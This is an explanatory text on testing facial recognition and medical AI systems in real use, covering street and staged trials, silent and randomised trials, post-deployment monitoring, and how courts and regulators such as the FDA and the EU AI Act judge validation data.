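A lawyer can sample the documents that a review will cover, but nobody can sample next year's passengers or patients. A tester can instead collect cases at the place where people will use the system, before or after anyone starts acting on its answers. There are four main kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What the tester does | What it adds | What it costs or leaves out |
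|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Runs the system on cases that somebody collected earlier | Many cases, and the same ones for every system | It is cheap, but cameras, staff and people at the site may differ |
| Staged trial | Asks volunteers to use the system in a mock-up or at the site | The real camera, with people whose identities are known | Volunteers cost money and may behave differently from the public |
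| Silent trial | Runs the system on real cases as they arrive, but shows nobody its answers | The real mix of cases, including faults and missing inputs | Someone has to find the right answers, and staff never react to the system's |
| Trial with real decisions | Lets staff act on the answers | The effect on staff and on the people they serve | Mistakes can hurt people, and useful results may need thousands of participants |

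The railway company could use all four tests at its yard gate. It could run the programs on old photographs, then ask 50 employees to walk up to the new camera. Next, it could leave the camera running for a month while employees still open the gate with their staff cards. The cards identify each person, so the company would get thousands of labelled images at almost no cost. Finally, it could let the camera open the gate, which is the only way to find out whether guards pay less attention once they trust it.

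### Why volunteers have to walk past a police camera

Live facial recognition compares faces in a street with a watchlist and alerts officers to any match. Suppose 38,000 people pass the camera in a day, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system recognises six. Officers can check each alert by stopping the person, but the other four walk on unnoticed. To measure misses, the police therefore need to put volunteers on a test watchlist and have someone record each time they pass the camera.

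*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test of this kind by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In the summer of 2022, about 400 people joined the crowds passing police cameras on four days in London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the rest were police cadets. A barcode scan after each of about 4,000 walks recorded who had passed and when.

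The police left the volunteers off their watchlist so that the test wouldn't interrupt police work. The laboratory later replayed the video against a test watchlist of the volunteers and about 178,000 custody photographs. It then replayed the video without the volunteers' photographs on the list, so that any match for a volunteer's face had to be false. This works only if no volunteer is among the custody photographs, so the laboratory checked suspiciously strong matches and removed four people from that collection. It ignored all matches for other people in the crowd, because nobody could tell which were correct.

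The program was NeoFace, from the company NEC. These are its results with one group of settings for detecting faces:

| Threshold | Walks on which it recognised the volunteer | Walks with a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |

At a match threshold of 0.60, looser settings for detecting faces raised the recognition rate to 89% and the false match rate to 0.30%. Mansfield estimates that with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the false match rate would fall to about one in 6,000, or about six false alerts on a day with 38,000 passers-by. If ten listed people passed and the system recognised nine, 60% of the alerts would be correct. If only one listed person passed, at most one alert in seven would be correct.

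The estimate of false matches is less certain than one from 4,000 independent walks would be, because only seven people accounted for all 12 false matches at the looser settings. There were none at a threshold of 0.64, but the test included only about 400 people, so by the $3/n$ rule, nearly 1% of the public could still be prone to false matches against a watchlist of that size.

The program matched photographs of the same volunteers much more easily. In about 4,000 searches with ordinary photographs and selfies, only 13 correct matches scored below 0.653. In the street, the program missed 21% of walks at the slightly lower threshold of 0.64. The photographers had usually taken a second picture if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut, but people walking past a street camera can't be asked to pose again.

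On the busiest day of the street test, the program recognised people shorter than 170 centimetres on 77% of walks and taller people on 91%, probably because the crowd blocked the camera's view of shorter people. Most of the under-20s were cadets who came that day, so their lower score of 84% may have been due more to the crowd than to their age.

Even this test was easier than normal use in some ways. The laboratory photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on or near the day they walked, and told them not to look down at their phones. All five days were sunny. The heat in Cardiff made the cameras fail, and the replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles. The laboratory then loosened the face detection settings for that video, and later for the London videos. It scored the new settings on the same videos that had prompted the changes, so the 89% may be slightly too high. But compression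 had damaged some of the saved video, which may have lowered the score.

### Error rates by group

Saved video lets testers try other programs on the same walks. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) did this with a program from Corsight, which recognised volunteers on 89% of walks at a threshold that some police deployments have used. NeoFace's average was about the same, but it scored 90% on 7 July and 83% on 16 July, while Corsight scored 84% and 85%. A place can therefore be harder for one program than for another, so a buyer can't allow for a difficult street by subtracting a fixed amount from a laboratory score.

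In October 2025 the National Physical Laboratory also published *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which tested Cognitec's program on stored photographs of the volunteers. British police use the program to search custody photographs after a crime. At a threshold of 0.9, it found the right person in 91.9% of searches and made no false matches. At 0.8, it found the right person in 99%, but 2.7% of searches for people outside the database produced a false match.

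The table gives the results by group. The thresholds and tasks differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Group | NeoFace, walks recognised | Corsight, walks recognised | Corsight, false matches at a looser threshold | Cognitec, false matches at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 91% | 89% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 90% | 92% | 0.44% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 83% | 88% | 2.67% | 9.9% |
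| Black men | 90% | 94% | 0.59% | 0.4% |
| White women | 89% | 89% | 0% | 0.1% |
| White men | 88% | 86% | 0% | 0.0% |

False matches were most common for Black women in both columns. The Corsight figure is very uncertain because its 21 false alerts at that threshold came from ten people, but the Cognitec gap between Black women and Black men is unlikely to be due to chance.

Mansfield treats a program as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. NeoFace met this standard at a match threshold of 0.60, although it recognised Black women on 83% of walks and everyone else on 90%. With only 60 Black women in the test, the true gap could be anywhere from nothing to about 14 points. A smaller test would have been even easier to pass, so a report of "no significant difference" should always include the range of differences the data allow.

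The Cognitec test also used a much smaller gallery than the police do. It had about 180,000 photographs, while the police database has more than 19 million, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. At the same threshold, a search of the full database would probably produce false matches far more often.

### A staged checkpoint

The US Department of Homeland Security runs staged trials at a test site in Maryland that resembles an airport. In 2022, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*, 575 volunteers from 54 countries took part over 11 days. They walked through in small groups, and the cameras had to photograph people who had consented while avoiding bystanders. The department paired each of four camera systems with each of ten matching programs, making 40 combinations.

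The Department of Homeland Security aimed to identify at least 95% of people in groups of two and four. According to Federal News Network's *DHS S&T concludes facial recognition can work for small groups*, the best combination identified 97%, in less than two seconds per person. Defense Daily reports that 17 of the 40 combinations reached 95%. The department had chosen six camera systems, but one company withdrew before installation and another during it. A buyer would want to know about such difficulties, which a test on stored photographs can't reveal.

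ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T's Biometric Tech Rally Highlights Efficacy of Group Facial Recognition Systems* reports that when the systems failed, the cause was usually the camera, not the matching program. Results also depended heavily on how well a camera handled different skin tones, according to Nextgov's *DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration* (2023). NIST's laboratory tests use stored photographs, so they leave out this source of error.

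In a staged trial with 575 people, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and some of the best combination's lead over the other 39 is probably due to luck. Like a street trial, a staged trial of this size is also too small to measure very low false match rates, so it is best for choosing a camera and finding out whether people can use it.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The best-known study of a medical system where it is used is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). The researchers watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using a Google program to look for diabetic retinopathy. Nurses had previously sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The program could give one in under ten minutes and had been more than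 90% accurate in the laboratory.

MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images in the clinics. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some clinics also had slow internet connections, and one nurse said they could screen only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

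If the program rejected 21% of images and was correct on 90% of the rest, only 71% of images would get a correct answer on the day they were taken. Nobody could have predicted this figure from a validation set of good scans, because the rejection rate depended on the lighting and the pace of work in the clinics. The clinics could raise the figure without changing the program, by darkening a room or giving nurses more time.

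A later report, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured accuracy when patients in Thailand's national screening programme received the program's results immediately. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. Among 7,651 patients, the program was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time. It caught 91.4% of such cases, while the specialists caught 84.8%, and the two were almost equally good at recognising healthy patients.

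This is good evidence that the program can work on real patients, but all of them received its results, so there was no comparison group without the program. The comment *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* lists several questions about possible benefits that the study left open, including whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to see the specialist. If patients didn't go for treatment, the program could be more accurate than the specialists and still not save anyone's sight.

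### Silent trials and randomised trials

Before doctors act on a program's answers, a hospital can run it on new scans without showing them the results. Suppose the program receives 3,000 chest scans over three months while radiologists work as usual. The hospital might discover that the program can't open 150 of the scans, and that another 200 results arrive after the doctor has already treated the patient. A test on stored scans would probably miss both problems, because someone would have already converted the files and nobody would be waiting for the results.

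The hospital still has to find out which answers were right, so specialists should read every scan on which the program and the radiologist disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. The hospital also needs a rule for handling urgent findings from the silent program. One option is to show them to a second doctor after a short delay, which protects patients but means the trial is no longer completely silent.

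Even a perfect silent trial can't show how people will use the system's answers. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did worse than a Google search when volunteers asked them for help. It attributes the drop to how the volunteers phrased their questions. Doctors can also misuse a good program by ignoring its warnings or trusting it when it is wrong.

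A randomised trial can measure the effect on patients. Researchers divide patients or clinics at random into a group with the program and a group without it, then compare what happens to them. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of patients with a good outcome in the two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

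patients in each group. If the program raises the share of patients who get treatment in time from 60% to 70%, the trial needs about 350 in each group. If it raises the number of cancers found by screening from five to six per 1,000 people, it needs about 86,000 in each group.

Dividing patients within one clinic can also hide the program's benefit. The Thai nurses Beede and colleagues interviewed expected to get better at reading images by seeing the program's results, and a nurse who did would treat patients in both groups better. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole clinics to one group or the other, but they would then need more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial would need about 3.5 times as many patients, or more than 1,200 per group instead of 350.

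### Errors that never come back

Once a system is in use, the mistakes people report are an unreliable measure of its accuracy, because some mistakes are much more likely to be reported than others. For example, an employee will complain at once if the yard gate wrongly refuses them, but a stranger it wrongly admits will not report the mistake.

A hospital's records can overstate a diagnostic program's sensitivity because they omit some of the cases it missed. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have a disease. The program flags 400 of them and misses the other 100. Over the next year, only 15 of those 100 return to the hospital and are correctly diagnosed. The others move away, go to another hospital or don't yet have symptoms. According to the hospital's records, the program found 400 of 415 cases, or 96%, but its true sensitivity is 80%. Waiting longer would reveal more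 of the missed cases, but some of the patients diagnosed later could have developed the disease after the screening.

Treatment that prevents an illness can also make a correct warning look false, just as it can make accurate risk estimates look too high. If a program correctly warns doctors about 40 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents 25 of the cases, those 25 warnings will look like false alarms in the hospital's records.

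Warnings can also make a program look better than it is, because doctors may order more tests for the patients it flags, which is another source of verification bias.

A silent trial avoids both problems because nobody acts on the warnings, but it is hard to repeat once doctors depend on the system. The hospital could withhold a random share of warnings, but this would be hard to justify if it already had good evidence that they help. Otherwise, specialists can assess a random sample of patients using only what was known at the time of the warning. Their judgments are less certain than seeing what happens without a warning, but this method doesn't put anyone at extra risk.

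### Monitoring after installation

The most direct way to monitor a system is to choose cases at random every month and establish the right answer for each, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose a system was right 95% of the time when it was installed. The tester wants to notice if this falls to 90%, without raising too many false alarms. The table gives three possible rules:

| Cases checked | Raise the alarm at | Chance of a false alarm at 95% accuracy | Chance of noticing a fall to 90% |
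|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 errors | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 errors | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 errors | 4% | 86% |

With 50 cases, the tester would probably miss a doubling of the error rate. About 200 cases are enough for a reasonable check. An archive that transcribes old registers could compare 200 random words a month with the page. But to notice a doubling in the share of diseased patients the system misses, a hospital needs 200 patients *with the disease*, or a random sample of about 10,000 people if 2% have it.

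Repeating the check every month makes a false alarm more likely. With 200 cases, the chance is 4.4% per check before rounding, but 42% for at least one false alarm in a year. The tester can respond to an alarm by checking another 200 cases and acting only if these also contain at least 16 errors. This cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 2%, while a real fall in accuracy to 90% would still trigger both alarms in the same month about 73% of the time.

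Comparing new inputs with those in the validation set takes less work, because nobody has to establish the right answers. The railway company could track the brightness of images, the angle of faces and the share of images the system rejects. In Cardiff, this check could have shown within minutes that the replacement camera was capturing smaller faces. A hospital could track patients' ages and how often blood results are missing. A change in the inputs is only a reason to investigate, since the system may still be accurate. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, as when safer surgery made EuroSCORE overestimate the risk of death.

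The organisation should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. For the yard gate, the rule might be to retest in any of these cases:

- Two samples in a row contain too many errors.
- The share of dim or angled images moves outside a stated range.
- Anyone changes the camera, the software version or the threshold.
- A year has passed since the last full test.

The rule should also state what happens in the meantime, such as going back to staff cards.

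New software may need testing even if the seller says it is better. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The police could easily check this on the volunteers' photographs from 2022, but the results wouldn't reflect later changes in cameras or in the people the police search for.

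Without a rule, the people who use a system may resist a change that makes their work harder. Wilding and Boffey report that British police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a facial recognition system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Fewer suspects could mean fewer false matches, more missed criminals or both, so settling the complaint requires measuring both kinds of error at each setting.

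## How courts and regulators judge a validation set

A hospital or a police force can test a system on its own site, but a judge, a defendant or a regulator usually has to rely on a test that somebody else ran. They need to know which cases the tester included and left out, where the right answers came from, and how closely the test resembled the use in question. They have some legal power to get this information, but often less than they need.

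### Rule 702 and the error rate

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses. The side that calls an expert has to convince the judge that each of these is more likely true than not:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

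The Daubert standard comes from a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Court set no maximum error rate. A judge who hears that handwriting examiners made definite false matches on 3.1% of different-writer comparisons still has to decide whether that rate is low enough and whether the writing samples were similar to the disputed document.

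Nutter, in *Machine Learning Evidence*, argues that machine learning will usually satisfy the Daubert standard, but that its error rates need more care than the other factors. If a program's very low error rate was measured on people unlike the defendant, the fourth condition fails, because nobody has shown that the method works reliably on the facts of the case. One of his examples is a facial recognition system with a reported accuracy of 97.35% on photographs of which an estimated 83.5% showed white people. If the test cases divided in the same proportion and the system was right 99% of the time for white people, it was right only 89% of the time for everyone else, which is the relevant figure for a defendant who is not white.

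He also cites *Gender Shades*' error rates of nearly 35% for darker-skinned women, but that study didn't test identification. NIST's false match rates for different groups would support his argument better.

No validation set will match a defendant in every respect, so a lawyer can always find some difference, such as the make of the camera or the defendant's new glasses. Nutter doesn't give a rule for how close the match has to be, and says it depends on what the evidence is meant to prove. A reasonable test is whether the difference could plausibly change the error rate enough to matter, as a steep camera angle clearly could and the colour of a suspect's jacket probably couldn't.

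The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar objection in *State v. Loomis* (2016), about a program called COMPAS that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. An expert for the defendant complained that the sentencing judge didn't even know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court still allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, provided the scores came with written warnings about their limits.

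Nutter also suggests that lawyers ask how many examples the developers used, where those examples came from, whether the programmers created extra ones by distorting the originals, and who labelled them. The labels may have come from strangers working from home for small payments, or from another program. Most of these questions concern the training data, but they are more useful to a court when asked about the validation set, because the quality of a program's training data does not by itself show how well it will do on a fair test.

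### Validity and reliability

An expert who calls a system "highly reliable" could mean two different things. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, separate validity, which is how accurately a system measures, classifies or predicts what it is supposed to, from reliability, which is how consistently it does so in the same or similar circumstances. (Grimm was a federal judge when they wrote the article, and the other two are the computer scientists who recommended three-part samples for document review.)

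A facial recognition program that returns the same wrong man every time an officer submits a certain image is consistent but inaccurate. A chatbot may be inconsistent as well as inaccurate. Papers prepared for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describe a New York case in which an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The court tried a calculation in Copilot and got a different figure each time it asked the same question.

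A tester can measure consistency by running the same cases twice, but needs cases with known answers to measure validity. Judges use "reliable" for both, because the Supreme Court explained in *Daubert* that the reliability of scientific evidence depends on its scientific validity. A lawyer should therefore ask whether an expert has measured consistency or validity.

Grimm and colleagues also warn about "function creep", when people use a system for something its developers didn't design or test it for. Test results may show that a program is good enough to give detectives a list of eight possible suspects, because the detectives are supposed to rule most of them out. The same results wouldn't justify telling a jury that the first name on the list is the culprit.

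### The proposed rule for machine evidence

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a program's output without an expert. For example, a technician could print the result and tell the court only which button he pressed. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would require a machine's output to meet the same four conditions for admission if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and electronic scales.

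Under a draft note to the rule, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". This is close to Nutter's argument and to the idea of targeted validation in medicine. When nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges would exclude the result in most cases. But a party could still get it admitted by showing how the developers trained the system and, for instance, producing validation studies with a low error rate.

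Legal scholars disagree about whether testing can make up for a missing explanation. In an article quoted in the committee's papers, Jurs and DeVito argue that a judge must be able to follow how a system got from its data to its conclusion, because a system can be right for the wrong reason. They mention a program that seemed to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. Feigenson and Carney think that good independent tests could be enough. They borrow a question from a well-known AI textbook about whether you would rather fly in a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or in one that has completed 100 flights.

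The horse program would have failed a test on pictures without the tag, so a good validation set can expose a shortcut even if nobody can explain the program. But somebody has to think of including such pictures, and an explanation of the program helps them do so. The aircraft example also makes testing look stronger than it is. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 safe flights are compatible with a crash rate of about 3%, which is too high for passengers to accept. Feigenson and Carney themselves say that tests good enough for a court don't yet seem to exist for generative AI.

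Courts can accept much weaker evidence under existing law. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman put an Apple AirTag, a small tracker, in an envelope to find out where her missing post was going. She had tested the method once before, on a letter to her brother, which arrived. A federal appeals court found this one test sufficient under the rule on authenticity, which has a lower standard of proof than Rule 702. One successful test may be acceptable for a familiar tracking device, but it would be almost worthless for validating facial recognition.

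### What happened to Rule 707

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with only the Department of Justice opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Of the 59 comments in the committee's summary, three supported the rule as written, 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it.

Lawyers for Civil Justice opposed Rule 707 as too permissive. It wanted courts to presume that machine opinions need an expert, and feared the rule would let parties offer them without one. The American Association for Justice thought the rule was too broad, because it might make courts re-examine location data and security footage that they now admit routinely. Others objected to the cost of hiring experts, and an association of federal magistrate judges preferred to wait and see what problems arose.

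The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that the rule would cover only output equivalent to expert opinion and would make such evidence harder to admit than it is now. Grimm and Grossman supported the rule. They expected judges to order early disclosure of AI evidence, so not every case would need a full hearing on reliability.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) adds that the committee planned a symposium of lawyers and technology specialists. In June the committee above it returned the proposal for revision and further study. At expert panels on 15 October, speakers had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*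 (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges therefore still have to apply the existing rules.

### Face matches that courts don't examine

Even a strict rule about evidence wouldn't apply to most police searches. In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, Rouse found only three American appeals court decisions between 2001 and 2025 on police use of facial recognition, and none assessed the technology's accuracy.

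He attributes this to what he calls "witness-washing". An officer uses a facial recognition program to search a database with an image from a security camera and picks one of the results. The officer then puts that person's photograph in a line-up with those of people known to be innocent. If a witness chooses the suspect, prosecutors present the witness's choice and never mention the program. In 2017 a Maryland court accepted the idea behind this practice, writing that reliability didn't matter because the computer's match was only a guide for investigators.

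Face searches used only for leads might not need validation if investigators always checked those leads independently. Police follow anonymous tips too, and nobody validates those. But a line-up is a poor check on a face search. The program has already picked somebody who looks like the culprit, so the witness is likely to make the same mistake. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, although the victim had indicated that the carjacker was not pregnant. She spent 11 hours in jail, and the case was dismissed after a month.

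A federal court in Missouri ruled on a similar arrest in *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025). The plaintiff, who had gone to jail largely because of a false match, sued the St. Louis police. He alleged that the database consisted largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and that nobody had trained the officers to use the program. The court refused to dismiss his claim about training. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how accurate the program was. The allegation about the database matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because a culprit who had never had a traffic ticket might not have been in the database, and then every possible match would have been wrong.

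A judge who signs an arrest warrant may know even less. Torpey (2026) reports in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* that police arrested Robert Dillon over an attempted child abduction. According to a complaint his lawyers want to file, the police never told the judge that other face searches had contradicted the match, or that number plate cameras had no record of his vehicles. A court may reject these allegations. If the match's 93% was a similarity score, as such figures usually are, it wasn't the probability that Dillon was the man in the video. To estimate that probability, the judge would have needed the program's false match rate, the size of the gallery and the other evidence.

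Defendants can ask for this information if they know a search took place. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reversed a decision that denied a defendant details of the facial recognition search in his case.

### Data rules in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a company before it sells a system, so they apply even if nobody sues. The Act uses "validation data" mainly to mean what medical researchers would call tuning data. It uses "testing data" to mean the cases for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. Readers of a company's documents under the Act should therefore look for its results on the testing data.

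For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A company that tested a program for railway platforms only on studio portraits would find it hard to claim that it had met this requirement. Mukundan and colleagues point to a less obvious duty in the same article concerning the company's assumptions about what its data measure. For example, arrest records partly measure where police looked for crime.

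Other articles require companies to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and to state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative" with a number, and probably couldn't, since the right number depends on the task. For many high-risk uses, the company assesses its own compliance without an outside examiner. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions state in advance what they will do if the evidence doesn't support a claim, such as restricting the system's use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions about people.

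None of the high-risk duties apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including many kinds of facial recognition, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices.

### What the FDA asks about test data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including diagnostic programs, before companies can sell them. Its most detailed advice on test data for AI is a draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA planned to finalise it during the 2026 fiscal year, so a company preparing an application should check for a newer version. Even final guidance doesn't bind companies.

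The draft warns AI developers that it uses "validation" in the medical sense, and advises companies to explain:

- how they collected the test data and kept them separate from the data they used in development
- how well the patients, clinics and equipment in the data represent those the device is for
- how they established the right answers, including the qualifications of any clinicians who supplied them
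- how the device performed in relevant groups of patients, with the uncertainty of each result

If the data come from abroad, the company should also explain why the results apply to American patients.

The company chooses the cases and runs the test, and the FDA mostly reviews the results. Companies bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale, which does not establish that they are accurate at a particular hospital. The public usually gets only a summary of the evidence, which may not include enough detail to judge the validation set. The draft encourages companies to publish more, such as a short standard description of the model and its test data.

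Software also changes after approval. Under separate guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company can get some future changes authorised in advance if it specifies how it will test them. If it uses the same test cases for each update, they will gradually become a tuning set.

### Checklists for published studies

Doctors and hospitals often have to judge a system from a journal article. Researchers have written checklists of what such an article should disclose. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a patient's present or future condition. STARD-AI (2025) extends an older checklist, STARD, to studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose disease.

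| | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Where and when the data come from, who was eligible, and how the evaluation data differ from the development data | Where, when and how researchers found the patients, and how severe their disease was |
| Exclusions | How many people entered and left the study, and how researchers handled missing data | The same, plus what they did with inconclusive results |
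| Inputs | What each input means, and how and when staff measured it | What data the system received, and how researchers prepared them |
| Reference standard | How and when researchers determined the outcome, and who judged it | Which standard they used and why, and whether those applying it knew the system's answers |

A study can satisfy every item on the checklist and still be bad. For example, researchers who compare cancer patients with healthy volunteers comply by disclosing the comparison. The disclosure does let readers discount the specificity, which they might otherwise believe. An article that omits an item isn't necessarily hiding a problem, but a buyer should ask the authors about it before relying on the result.

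### Judging a claim of "98% accurate"

Suppose a company offers a hospital a program that finds broken wrists on X-rays, and advertises it as "98% accurate". The hospital wants to use it on patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. It can ask these questions in order:

| Question | An answer that narrows the claim | An answer that sinks it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the 98% count? | Fractures and healthy wrists together | The company can't give separate figures |
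| Whose X-rays are they? | Adults at two other hospitals | All the fractures came from one hospital and all the healthy wrists from another |
| Did the developers use these patients before? | They chose between a few versions of the program on them | Many of the same patients were in the training data |
| When did staff take the X-rays? | Some came after treatment | All the fractures were already in plaster |
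| Which X-rays did the company remove? | Blurred ones, before running the program | Ones that the program got wrong |
| Who decided which wrists were broken? | One radiologist | An earlier version of the program |

An answer in the last column means that the 98% is no evidence that the program is good, so the company has to run a new test. Such an answer doesn't prove that the program is bad.

Say the company tested the program on 2,000 X-rays and it was right about 1,960, or 98%. It identified 170 of the 200 fractured wrists, a sensitivity of 85%, and cleared 1,790 of the 1,800 healthy ones, a specificity of 99.4%. A program that labelled every X-ray "no fracture" would have been 90% accurate on the same set.

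The X-rays came from adults at two other hospitals, and none of the patients had been in the training or tuning data. The result is therefore fair for those hospitals, but it doesn't cover children, whose growing bones look different on an X-ray. The hospital should either not use the program on children or ask for a separate test for them.

Next, the hospital learns that 80 of the 200 fractures were already in plaster, because the patients had come back for a check-up. The program found all 80, perhaps by detecting the plaster. It found 90 of the other 120, which is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 82%. Newly arrived patients don't have plaster casts, so the hospital should use the 75% figure instead of the 85%.

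The company had also removed 300 unclear X-rays of new patients before the test, and 50 of these showed fractures. If a radiologist will read every unclear X-ray, the 75% still applies to the clear ones. If the program works alone at night and can't read the unclear ones, it will find 90 of 170 fractures, or 53%.

Finally, one radiologist supplied all the answers by looking at the same X-rays the program read. Some wrist fractures don't show up until a later scan. If later scans of the new patients revealed 30 more fractures that both the radiologist and the program had missed, the program would have found 90 of 150, or 60%. Unless the company has such scans, it can only claim that the program finds fractures a radiologist can see on an X-ray.

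A judge could insist on these answers before letting a jury hear the 98%, and the FDA could ask for them before the program went on sale. A hospital can't require them, but it can refuse to buy the program. The evidence supports only the claim that the program finds about three quarters of the fractures a radiologist can see, on clear X-rays of newly arrived adults at two other hospitals. That is too low for it to replace a radiologist. It might still be useful as a second reader that catches fractures a tired doctor has overlooked, since it raised only ten false alarms on 1,800 healthy wrists. To find out, the hospital would have to run the program on its own new patients, without showing doctors its results, until they included at least 100 fractures, and then count how many fractures the program found that the doctors had missed.
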